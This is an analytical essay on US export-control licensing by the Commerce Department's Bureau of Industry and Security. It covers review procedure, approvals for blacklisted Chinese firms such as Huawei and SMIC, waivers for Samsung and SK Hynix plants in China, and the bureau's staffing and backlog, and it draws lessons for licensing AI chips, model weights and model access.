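# Case-by-case licensing of dangerous AI capabilities: what the export-control record shows about capture and leakage

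## How a case-by-case license works, and how it can fail

Under a licensing system, a government makes a class of transactions illegal and then permits some of them, one at a time, on application. Governments use licensing for goods that are too risky to sell freely but too valuable to ban outright. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses most "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. "Export controls are not export bans," the agency wrote in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*, a 2024 account of its policy toward China. BIS has applied licensing to the advanced chips that train and run AI systems since October 2022, and the government extended it to AI models in 2026.

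### One application, step by step

Suppose a US server maker wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia H200s, a data-center chip for AI, to a cloud company in Shanghai. The seller first has to work out whether it needs a license. It finds the chip's classification number on the Commerce Control List (advanced AI chips fall under 3A090) and checks that number against the destination. The sale may also need a license because of the chips' intended use, or because the buyer is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign firms and persons to whom exports need a license. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter (an is-informed letter). Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as an export (a deemed export), so it can require a license too. A seller unsure of the classification can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer under *Part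 750*, the part of the export regulations on processing applications.

The seller then files electronically, naming the item, the end use and every party to the deal. BIS has nine days to check the classification and the paperwork. It can decide a case alone, but it normally refers sensitive cases to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and the regulation behind them. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

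When the departments disagree, the application climbs a ladder that President Clinton (1995), in *Executive Order 12981*, laid down:

| Stage | Who decides | Days to decide | Days to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | – |
| Review by departments | Defense, Energy and State recommend | 30 | – |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14 | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
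| Export Administration Review Board, under the Secretary of Commerce | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
| Final appeal | The President | – | – |

The deadlines add up to exactly 90 days, the legal limit for settling an application or sending it to the President. An application can take longer, though, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, US officials check the buyer abroad, or the US government seeks assurances from a foreign government. Dissent also gets harder at higher levels. An appeal to the Advisory Committee needs the support of a Senate-confirmed official, and an appeal to the Review Board needs the support of the department's head, so most disagreements presumably end at lower levels.

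Our server maker can get one of four answers. A plain approval covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. It generally lasts four years, BIS can revoke it without notice, and a false statement in the application voids it. An approval with conditions adds requirements, such as a volume limit or a report. A denial begins with a letter stating the reasons; the applicant has 20 days to respond and, once the denial is final, 45 days to appeal. BIS can also return the application without action, typically because of a defect it could not fix, and the review period starts over if the applicant resubmits. BIS's published totals for blacklisted Chinese firms combine denials, revocations and returned applications, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials refused.

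License conditions are less secure than the procedure suggests. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes seven licenses that Defense officials identified as having had conditions removed by BIS after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. The officials found out by accident while searching old cases for precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven, and explained that the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the transaction. BIS may well have been right about that, but it still changed the terms of a joint decision without telling the other agencies.

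### The requirement and the policy

A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally makes changes to the Entity List. Each entry has two columns, which BIS's *Entity List* page treats separately. "License Requirement" gives the goods for which an exporter needs permission, and "License Review Policy" gives the standard officials use to judge the application. An exporter can therefore need a license to sell the same goods to two listed buyers but have very different chances of getting it. Most listed parties are subject to a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse unless the applicant shows why they should not. Sichuan University instead gets case-by-case review, in which officials judge each application on its merits, with no stated presumption either way.

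The H200 chip shows how much the review policy can matter even when the license requirement stays the same. Until January 15, 2026, an application to ship it to China met a presumption of denial. On that day BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) substituted case-by-case review for chips below two technical ceilings, a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second and a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Exporters still needed a license, but an application that would probably have been refused the day before now had an uncertain outcome, provided it included some new certifications. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so a company's application for chips in Shanghai could be reviewed on its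 merits while its application for identical chips in Bangkok would probably be refused.

Case-by-case review is a convenient route for an administration that wants to loosen a control, because the chips still "require a license". BIS had itself warned against relying on this method. In its 2024 account, it described country-wide limits based on technical capability as "more durable and effective" than a sole focus on particular firms and case-by-case reviews.

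A change of policy also changes which applications companies file. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year after the January rule, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. In 2024 it had made the same point about the Entity List, saying that exporters can read the review policy and so mostly file applications they think will pass. An approval rate is therefore poor evidence of how strict officials are, because even a strict policy can produce a high approval rate if exporters understand it.

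### Capture, leakage and the two errors

Capture means that a regulator's decisions come to serve the firms it regulates, or a political patron, instead of the purpose of the law. In a hypothetical case, reviewers mark a chip sale for refusal, the seller's chief executive complains to the White House, and the regulator then approves the sale even though nothing in the file suggests that the risk has changed.

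Capture is harder to identify in real cases because the law requires officials to weigh some commercial interests. Since 1969 Congress has required the government to consider whether a buyer could get comparable goods from a foreign source, and BIS treats damage to American innovation as a national security risk in its own right. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the H200 change in BIS's announcement by arguing that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". An honest licensor could give that reason, but a chip company would have supplied it too, so a decision that pleases industry is weak evidence of capture. Better evidence comes from the procedure, such as whether someone overruled the reviewers, whether that person left reasons on file, and whether the same facts got a different answer after a meeting. Capture can also lead to delays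 or denials, because a patron can hold up the license of a company out of favor.

Leakage means that a controlled capability reaches people the license should exclude. It can be illegal, as when a trader buys chips for a permitted country and secretly reships them elsewhere (diversion). It can also happen through transactions the rule does not specifically address. A Chinese company unable to buy advanced chips could rent the same chips in a third country's data center and use them over the network, and BIS had no control written for that case until November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) then required a license for chips when the exporter knows that a data center will use them to supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. There is some dispute about whether the earlier rentals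 were lawful. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, called BIS's assertions about past deals "contestable".

A licensor can err on an application by approving something dangerous or by refusing or delaying something safe. The items BIS has approved for Sichuan University include components for treating tumors and infectious diseases at the university's hospital. If the components went to the hospital as licensed, a refusal would have hurt patients and protected nobody. Delay counts as the same kind of error as refusal because a customer who needs equipment this quarter will buy elsewhere, and the seller will have no statement of reasons and no denial to appeal. US firms told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that reviews were taking longer and that they had less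 information about the status of their applications, according to its paper *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.

Wrongly blocking an export draws more complaints than wrongly approving one. A company that loses a sale knows it, and can call its lawyers and a member of Congress. The people endangered by a bad approval usually do not know that anyone applied for a license, and the harm may surface years later in a foreign laboratory. This difference should push officials toward approval. But an official who approves the export of a chip that turns up in a weapons program can expect blame that a slow official will never face, which encourages delay. It is hard to say in general which pressure is stronger.

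Leakage can occur even if BIS decides every application correctly, because buyers can still get the capability through smuggling or rental. Stricter refusals can make leakage worse, since a buyer with no lawful route will pay a smuggler more.

### What changes when the object is a model

BIS's terms for the H200 depend on chips being countable. The exporter must certify that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and inspectors can later visit the buyer and count the machines. If officials wrongly approve 1,000 chips, the error is limited to those chips, which become outdated over time.

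Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. A volume cap doesn't work for weights because they are a file that the holder can duplicate with almost no effort. An inspector can confirm that a copy is on a particular server but not that no other copy exists, and revoking the license doesn't retrieve any copies. Almost all the protection therefore has to come from the recipient's security, which must be in place before the transfer. A January 2025 rule that BIS never enforced added a classification for certain model weights, 4E091, to US rules. The November 2026 rule deleted it, as Morrison Foerster noted.

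A developer can also keep the weights and sell access over a network. The model never moves, so a law about shipments fits this arrangement badly. In one respect, though, access is easier to control than a chip in a foreign warehouse, because the provider can log what a customer does and cut the customer off at once. One difficulty is that a customer may be a front for someone else. Another is that a popular AI service has many millions of users, while BIS processed 37,943 license applications in 2023, by GAO's count. Nobody could review that many users individually the way BIS reviews exports.

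"Licensing AI" can therefore mean permission for any of four acts. A developer would need a training license before starting a large training run. No model would exist yet, so officials would have to judge the planned amount of computing, the site's security, and the tests the developer promises to do. A release license would govern whether the developer may offer a finished model to the public. Officials could test the model, but if they refused the license, the company's own staff could still use it. A license to transfer weights would let the developer give a copy to a named recipient, such as a foreign cloud provider. This license most resembles an ordinary export license and is the hardest to take back. An access license would determine whether a given user, or a class of users, may use a model that stays on the developer's machines.

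The acts overlap when a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Publication releases the model and transfers its weights to everyone at once, and later decisions about access cannot affect the copies. Licensing only one act can leave the others unregulated. For example, a government that licensed only public release would have no control over a private transfer of the same weights a week earlier.

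### Five questions for every case

Chip sales, blacklisted buyers and AI models raise different technical problems, but the same five questions apply to all of them: who decides, what information they use, what the government publishes, how the rule changes, and what gets past the controls.

Four departments formally share the decisions on US exports, but one person may matter more in practice. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (Transport Topics) cites several people who said that Under Secretary Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. The regulations give the under secretary a defined role only in appeals, and earlier holders of the post rarely touched individual applications. Authority can also move outside BIS. Its press release announcing the November rule on rented computing (BIS, 2026) attributed the text to the Treasury and the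 National Security Council, even though the rule was BIS's own.

The departments do not all have access to the same information. GAO found that BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified site that few Defense and Energy staff can open, and that Energy officials do not always know a report exists. Some reviewers have recommended denial just to get more information through the dispute process, so a recorded recommendation to deny may not mean that the reviewer opposed the export. Commerce agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, including better access to information, but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further.

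The public sees much less, because the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls requires the government to withhold applications and licenses unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that disclosure is in the national interest. Congressional committees can demand the files. Since August 2025, the *Licensing* section has also required a report to Congress on applications involving blacklisted parties in arms-embargoed countries, listing the applicant, item, buyer, value and decision for each. Everyone else has to rely on totals, leaks and company statements.

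BIS can change the rule quickly. The same statute exempts export controls from the usual duty to take public comment and from ordinary court review, though the President must notify two congressional committees of proposed amendments in advance. The H200 policy took effect on the day BIS published it. ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under an earlier law with a similar exemption as "final and unreviewable". In May 2025, BIS announced by press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that it had issued that January. A year later, GAO concluded that the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, and the law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally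 rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

Of the five questions, what escapes licensing is the hardest to answer from official records, because BIS has no application for a shipment if nobody sought a license. The evidence has to come from prosecutions, checks on buyers after delivery, and estimates of how much computing power the excluded firms actually have.

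## Licenses and waivers for blacklisted Chinese firms and foreign-owned chip plants

BIS put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom networks, on the Entity List in May 2019, and added SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, in December 2020. It still approved about $335 billion in licenses involving listed Chinese parties from 2018 through 2023. BIS was more lenient with Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory-chip makers with plants in China, and for some years let suppliers ship American equipment to those plants without individual licenses. Outsiders know more about these decisions than about most of BIS's work because Congress repeatedly demanded data on the blacklisted firms.

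### Huawei's temporary license

BIS partly suspended Huawei's listing within days by issuing a temporary general license, which let anyone carry out certain transactions without applying. The license covered maintenance of customers' existing networks and equipment, service for phones already in use, and reports of security flaws. New business still needed an individual license.

The license was originally due to expire on August 19, 2019. On that day BIS extended it by 90 days and added 46 more Huawei affiliates to the list, according to Goodwin's *Huawei Temporary General License Modified, Extended 90 Days* (2019). In November it again extended the license on the last day, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License* (2019). A third extension ran to April 1, 2020, according to Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Renews Temporary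 General License for Huawei* (2020). BIS then moved the date to May 15 and finally to August 13, as stated in the Federal Register's *Temporary General License* (2020), so a license first issued for three months lasted almost fifteen.

The arrangement protected people who depended on Huawei equipment and spared their suppliers the paperwork, but BIS gave up reviewing each deal in advance, and its deadlines lost force. A year after the listing, the Commerce Department was still advising companies to start working out how the end of the license would affect them, according to AJOT's *DOC issues expected final 90 day extension of temporary general license*. The sixth deadline turned out to be the last, but a phone company that had seen five slip had little reason to believe it would hold.

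### What BIS approved for Huawei and SMIC

Exporters had to apply for a license to do new business with Huawei or SMIC. In its 2024 account of China licensing, BIS explained that both companies had mixed policies, dating from 2019 and 2020, that left room for case-by-case review. The common view, however, was that applicants faced a presumption of denial. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* described both companies' status that way in 2021.

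The licensing policy for SMIC had a particularly large loophole. BIS had limited its strictest treatment to tools "uniquely capable" of making chips at 10 nanometers or below (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). A tool that could also make older chips arguably fell outside that limit. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who later chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had warned that this wording might leave few or no restrictions on SMIC, as he recalled in a letter the committee published as *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC Is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls*.

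In November 2020 the committee asked BIS for licensing data on all listed Chinese companies. Six months later BIS supplied figures for only Huawei and SMIC, by the account of McCaul (2023), in *BIS Oversight Request Renewal*. The committee made them public in October 2021. They cover November 9, 2020, to April 20, 2021, and Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* gives the breakdown:

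| Outcome | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) |
| Denied | 2 ($57.4 million) | 1 ($57.4 million) |
| No outcome listed | 6 | 0 |

BIS approved applications worth more than $103 billion in under six months. It approved 91% of the SMIC applications and 67% of the Huawei ones. Foley Hoag gives 69% for Huawei because it leaves out the six applications with no listed outcome. The values of the denied applications for the two companies differ by only $2, so a single application naming both probably accounts for nearly all the denied value.

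BIS objected to the release, warning that "an arbitrary snapshot in time" risked politicizing licensing, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* (2021). Later figures partly supported the warning, although it sounds like an agency avoiding scrutiny.

### Two-thirds by number, 38% by value

From 2018 through 2023, BIS and the other departments reviewed 3,934 applications involving listed parties in China, according to totals BIS published in July 2024. They approved 2,641, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned 1,293, worth about $545 billion. The approval rate was 67% by number and 38% by value.

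The two rates differ because the unsuccessful applications were much bigger, averaging about $420 million against $127 million for the approved ones. Officials may have been tougher on large deals. Some of the gap could also come from the way BIS counts. If BIS returned an application because a document was missing, the exporter could file again, and the same sale might then appear once as returned and once as approved. BIS also counts a revoked license as unsuccessful, even if the exporter had already shipped goods under it.

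The approval rate also depends on the period measured. Listed Chinese parties were involved in 5 applications in 2018 and 1,751 in 2021, after Huawei and SMIC had joined the list. In 2021 BIS approved $222 billion of nearly $560 billion in applications, or about 40%. But from November 2020 to April 2021, the approval rate by value for Huawei and SMIC together was 77%. BIS did not approve $337 billion in 2021, and at most $31 billion of that could have come from the cases in the committee's first release. The rest involved other companies or came after April 20. The first release alone would make BIS look far more permissive than its record for the whole year suggests.

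Critics and defenders can cite very different denial rates without misquoting anything, depending on which companies they cover and whether they count returned applications as refusals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Urges BIS to Provide Legally Required Documents Before Hill Testimony* reports that "less than 1%" of applications for Huawei and SMIC were denied, or three out of 375 (0.8%). Counting the 65 returned applications as refusals raises the rate to 18%. In the committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023), McCaul gave a denial rate of 8% for all listed Chinese companies in the first three months of 2022, alongside more than $23 billion in approvals. BIS's own figure for 2018–2023 is about 33%, but that combines denials with revocations and returns.

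None of these is a good measure of how often BIS refused. Counting only formal denials understates refusals because, as Foley Hoag suggested, an exporter who senses opposition may ask for the application back, but counting every return overstates them because some applications came back only for lack of information. The number of returned applications that exporters never refiled would be the most useful figure, but BIS admitted in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that its totals leave this out. The totals also leave out the conditions on approved licenses, so a tightly limited sale and an unrestricted one count the same.

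### Testing BIS's defense

BIS's first defense is that exporters mostly file applications they expect to succeed. Export lawyers agree, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), but the six-year record supports this argument only partly. If exporters could predict BIS's decisions well, few applications should have failed, but a third did. The failed applications were larger on average than the successful ones, though some presumably failed because of paperwork problems.

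BIS also points out that approved goods are not always shipped. Exporters estimate in advance how much they will sell over the life of a license, and many licenses go partly unused, so the $335 billion is a poor estimate of what the Chinese companies received. BIS published no figure for actual shipments, so it is impossible to say how much smaller the real trade was. Overestimates do little to explain the 38% approval rate by value, because the $545 billion in failed applications also consists of exporters' estimates. Counts of goods would be more informative. In November 2026 the House committee released such counts for AI chips, and Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) put approvals at 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested.

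The third argument is that the rules cover some goods, such as office furniture, that pose little security risk, so approving a license is not necessarily a security failure. In August 2020 BIS extended Huawei's license requirement to many goods made abroad with American technology. Exporters then had to seek permission for exercise equipment, office furniture, and touchpads for tablets, none of which had needed a license before. They also had to apply when a listed company was only a middleman, and sometimes when it would receive nothing from the sale, as with test equipment that a foreign factory would use to make parts for Huawei.

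Furniture can't account for most of the record, however. BIS stressed that approvals in early 2022 mainly involved low-technology goods, many of them "EAR99", the category for items that the export rules cover but the control list doesn't name. But according to Foley Hoag, when BIS released the 2020–2021 data, it noted that nearly half of the items that were EAR99 or under antiterrorism controls alone were semiconductors. Such goods normally need no license for China, but they may still be valuable to a company that the government has singled out as a security concern. The Entity List exists mainly to control low-level goods for particular buyers.

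Finally, BIS argued that earlier administrations had set the policies it was applying. McCaul replied that Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of BIS, could change them. Both were right. A licensing officer who approved touchpads for Huawei was following a policy that allowed such sales, and whoever wrote that policy or chose to leave it in place had far more influence on the totals than any reviewer. BIS did revoke eight Huawei-related licenses in the first half of 2024.

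By then BIS had also given reviewers a clearer threshold for SMIC. Since October 2022, limits on advanced chipmaking have applied throughout China, and BIS reviews SMIC's license applications under them. The limits cover production of certain advanced logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or below. They also apply to companies BIS doesn't know about, which is probably part of why BIS called countrywide limits more durable than firm-by-firm review.

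All of these figures leave out sales that needed a license but were never reviewed because the exporter didn't apply. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed sales. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), it had shifted some assembly and testing to South Korea to avoid losing business after BIS listed a customer. Its compliance staff had wrongly treated the finished tools as foreign-made. Four months later BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million for selling sensors and software to Huawei without the licenses that the 2020 rule required. BIS found that Bosch's small American compliance team lacked the expertise to handle the new rule.

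### The House review and the overruled agencies

In December 2023 McCaul, by then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a 90-day review of BIS. His main charge was that the agency put commerce ahead of security and "routinely ignores" advice from the other departments (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS*, 2023).

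Much of the argument was about the Operating Committee, where the chair alone decides disputed applications. Commerce supplies the chair and also sits as a member. The committee's decisions without consensus rose 60% over fiscal years 2017–2019, according to McClafferty and Mince (2023), in *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach*. In his review, McCaul took this as a sign that Commerce was overriding objections too often, and recommended a majority vote. He also complained that short deadlines kept the other departments from giving their views, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*.

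The 60% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It counts decisions made without consensus, which doesn't show how often the chair sided with Commerce, and GAO later found that some reviewers recommend denial only to get more information. Even without the figure, the structure is objectionable because a department with a position on an application shouldn't also appoint the person who settles the dispute. GAO's discovery that BIS had removed agreed conditions from licenses is better evidence that the other departments had reason to complain.

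The review found that nearly 98% of exports to China of items on the Commerce Control List went without a license in 2020, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker*. If these exports needed no license, reviewers could not have refused them, and a tougher Operating Committee would have made no difference. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, BIS was approving 95% of applications to send China goods controlled for national security reasons as of August 2021. That rate is subject to the same self-selection as the Huawei data.

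The review also found that nobody had defined "presumption of denial", so each department could apply its own standard. McCaul wanted it to mean refusing essentially every application, for every listed company and every item. This would leave less room for lobbying and make decisions easier to predict, but it would block harmless goods such as office furniture as well as semiconductors. A narrower definition, with a published list of harmless goods, would seem to keep most of the benefit while blocking less harmless trade.

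Checks after approval are another weak point. In most countries, American officials can inspect a buyer for up to five years after shipment. McClafferty and Mince noted that in China they have 180 days and need the Chinese government's consent. A condition on how a Chinese buyer may use a machine is therefore hard to enforce for most of its working life.

Congress returned to these complaints in 2026. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 for a bill on how to resolve disputes between departments, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). McCaul also introduced a bill to enforce a presumption of denial for sensitive technology, according to his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026) reported that by late June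 the bill had passed the committee, and a Republican and a Democrat had introduced it in the Senate.

### From standing waivers to annual licenses

When BIS restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, the rules also affected Chinese factories owned by companies from South Korea, a US ally. SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi makes about 40% of the company's DRAM, the working memory in computers, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout*. BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix a waiver that month. In 2023 it made the waiver a standing arrangement by expanding the two companies' status as "validated end-users", after working with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole, Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025).

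The validated end-user program dates from 2007. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviews a foreign company's plant, and BIS then publishes the plant's name and the goods it may receive. Suppliers can ship those goods to that plant without a license. The company can then plan its purchases with more certainty, which matters a great deal when a production line takes months to set up. The government chooses the plant and the goods, and can later withdraw the status, but it no longer decides on each purchase in advance. If a plant slowly becomes more advanced using permitted goods, officials may not notice, because the company doesn't have to file new license applications.

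In August 2025 BIS decided that the program was a loophole. It removed Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese operations and the Dalian plant that SK Hynix had bought from Intel, effective December 31. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated that this would add 1,000 license applications a year and a total of 495 hours of paperwork, or about half an hour per application. Half an hour might be enough to fill in the form, but not to judge whether a particular machine maintains a factory or improves it.

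The companies avoided most of those applications. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025) reported that Commerce had proposed a "site license" with annual review. In December 2025, the government granted both companies a license covering equipment for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. Nam's *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026) notes that the annual licenses limit quantities and exclude equipment for upgrading technology or expanding capacity.

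An annual license gives officials a yearly chance to refuse and a forecast of what each plant will need. The company can keep its factory running but can't be sure of getting next year's equipment. This uncertainty may have encouraged early purchases. In August 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix were spending more on equipment for their Chinese plants and upgrading production lines there through 2027, even as access to Western tools became less predictable, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). These upgrades are hard to reconcile with a policy against them. The companies may have been using tools that needed no American license, or officials may have been interpreting "upgrade" narrowly.

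SK Hynix and Commerce have a similar disagreement over "expansion". SK Hynix wants to install American tools in an empty cleanroom at Dalian, and argues that this would add no capacity because it built the room in 2023. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) reported that Commerce has held up the licenses without formally denying them. SK Hynix's argument is weak, since the room can't produce chips until the tools are installed.

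The company can also offer investment in the United States. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two memory-chip plants in New York, partly with money from higher output at Dalian. The company's executives have met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August, once with Secretary Howard Lutnick present, and have worked with the department to revise the applications. A member of a congressional commission on China told Reuters that nothing would move "without a green light from the White House".

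Meetings of this kind don't prove capture, and officials need to understand a complicated plant before they license tools for it. In late October, Under Secretary Kessler still held to the policy against expansion. But if Commerce approves the tools in return for the New York investment, it will have reversed its position even though the risk at Dalian is the same. A federal tax credit for such investments expires at the end of 2026, so delaying approval from December to January could make it worth much less to SK Hynix.

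## The export bureau's staff and backlog

When Commerce neither grants nor denies a license, as with SK Hynix's tools for Dalian, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are deliberately holding the application or haven't reached it yet. Either is plausible at BIS. Applications grew for a decade while the licensing staff stayed the same size. Since early 2025, the bureau has also lost experienced people, and its leaders have taken closer control of individual cases.

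### More applications, same licensing staff

GAO counted 403 funded positions at BIS in fiscal 2013 and 585 in fiscal 2024. Export Administration, the arm that reviews applications and writes the rules, gained only one of the new positions, growing from 217 to 218. More than half went to an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars, and most of the rest went to enforcement. Over roughly the same period, the number of applications BIS processed each year rose 53%, from 24,782 to 37,943. That is about 114 applications per Export Administration position in 2013 and 174 in 2023, though many of these employees do other work.

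BIS couldn't show GAO how many reviewers it needed. It last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, to guide its budgets for 2018 through 2022, but it stopped mentioning the plan in its budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS officials told GAO that the employees who had worked on it were gone. In March 2024 the bureau wrote a new assessment calling for more enforcement and technical experts. The bureau said the numbers came from a staffing model, but it didn't include the model in the material it gave GAO. Officials also said that volatile funding discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead. Their reluctance is understandable, but an agency that can't say how long a review takes will struggle to convince Congress that it needs more reviewers.

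Poor information-sharing adds to the work. BIS processes applications on an unclassified system, while Defense, Energy and State review them on a classified one, and documents BIS uploads to its system don't carry over to theirs. Reviewers sometimes recommend denial just to see the full file, which also adds to the Operating Committee's caseload. BIS said it agreed in 2023 to stop removing license conditions on its own and to refer such cases for discussion. GAO doubted this would be enough, because the removals Defense had identified came after such discussions.

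GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan, better access to information, consultation before BIS changes conditions, and clear written guidance on using those conditions. GAO still lists all four recommendations as open. Commerce has refused to respond further, so early progress is unlikely.

### From 38 days to 62

The Bureau of Industry and Security's annual reports to Congress for fiscal years 2023 and 2025 give the official figures. The 2025 report uses the calendar year for licensing and doesn't break down the outcomes.

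| | Fiscal 2023 | Calendar 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 37,943 | about 30,500 |
| Approved | 85% | not given |
| Returned without action | 13% | not given |
| Denied | 2% | not given |
| Average processing time | 38 days | 62 days |

Critics of the current leadership often compare these two averages. In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, cited them as evidence that licensing had slowed under Lutnick and Kessler. But the 2025 report also gives an average of 60 days for calendar 2024. If that is right, nearly all of the slowdown came before Kessler took over in March 2025. The current leadership benefits from the 60-day figure, and Warren was still asking for a separate 2024 report in late July 2026. But the figure is the only official one for that year, and it weakens the claim that Kessler caused most of the increase.

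In 2023, BIS took an average of 201 days to answer requests to classify a product, although the regulations allow 14. An exporter unsure whether it needed a license could therefore wait more than six months before applying for one.

The Semiconductor Industry Association found that its members' license applications to ship chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics. This differs from BIS's figure of 62 days because it covers one industry, a few destinations and half a year. A person familiar with BIS's operations replied that chips for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is blacklisted. If so, the industry's figure covers unusually difficult cases.

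Processing times depend heavily on the mix of cases. Under Secretary Estevez told Congress that applications for China had averaged about 77 days, compared with 40 for all cases, according to the South China Morning Post. But the allied cases in 2025 took about as long as China cases had a few years earlier, which is striking even if the allied cases were difficult.

Shortly after the administration took office in 2025, licensing officers received instructions to suspend all processing, and the freeze was still in effect in March. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that he was "unaware" of any earlier freeze on that scale. BIS's report attributes slower reviews in 2025 to a 43-day government shutdown, but the shutdown came in the last quarter and can't have caused delays in the first half.

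### How many applications are waiting

Neither annual report gives the number of pending applications, but Little's law, a result from queueing theory, can be used to estimate it. In a stable queue, the average number of cases waiting equals the number that arrive per day multiplied by the average number of days each one takes. For example, if ten people an hour enter a shop and each stays half an hour, the shop has five customers on average.

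In fiscal 2023, BIS processed about 104 applications a day and averaged 38 days on each. In 2025, it processed about 84 a day and averaged 62 days. These figures imply that the number of pending applications grew by about 30%, from about 4,000 to about 5,200, while BIS decided a fifth fewer cases a day.

The second estimate is probably too low. Little's law applies only when cases leave the queue about as fast as they enter it, and BIS calculates its average only from applications it has finished. Suppose 100 applications arrive each day, and officials decide 80 easy ones in 30 days each and set the other 20 aside indefinitely. The official average stays at 30 days, and the formula gives 80 × 30 = 2,400 pending cases. But after a year the bureau has set aside 7,300 more, so the true figure is 9,700. If officials later decide the old cases, the average rises sharply even though service has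 improved.

Transport Topics cites two people who said the number of licenses processed fell by roughly 25% in 2025, and another who said applications fell by 15%. If both figures are right, and BIS kept up with applications in 2024, it received about 4,000 more applications in 2025 than it decided.

Exporters also report waits far longer than the official average. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) surveyed 31 firms between January and March 2026. Of those that answered the question, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports a later survey for the US-China Business Council, also with 31 respondents, in which 31% had applications that had been pending for one to two years. BIS's average excludes such applications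 until the bureau decides them.

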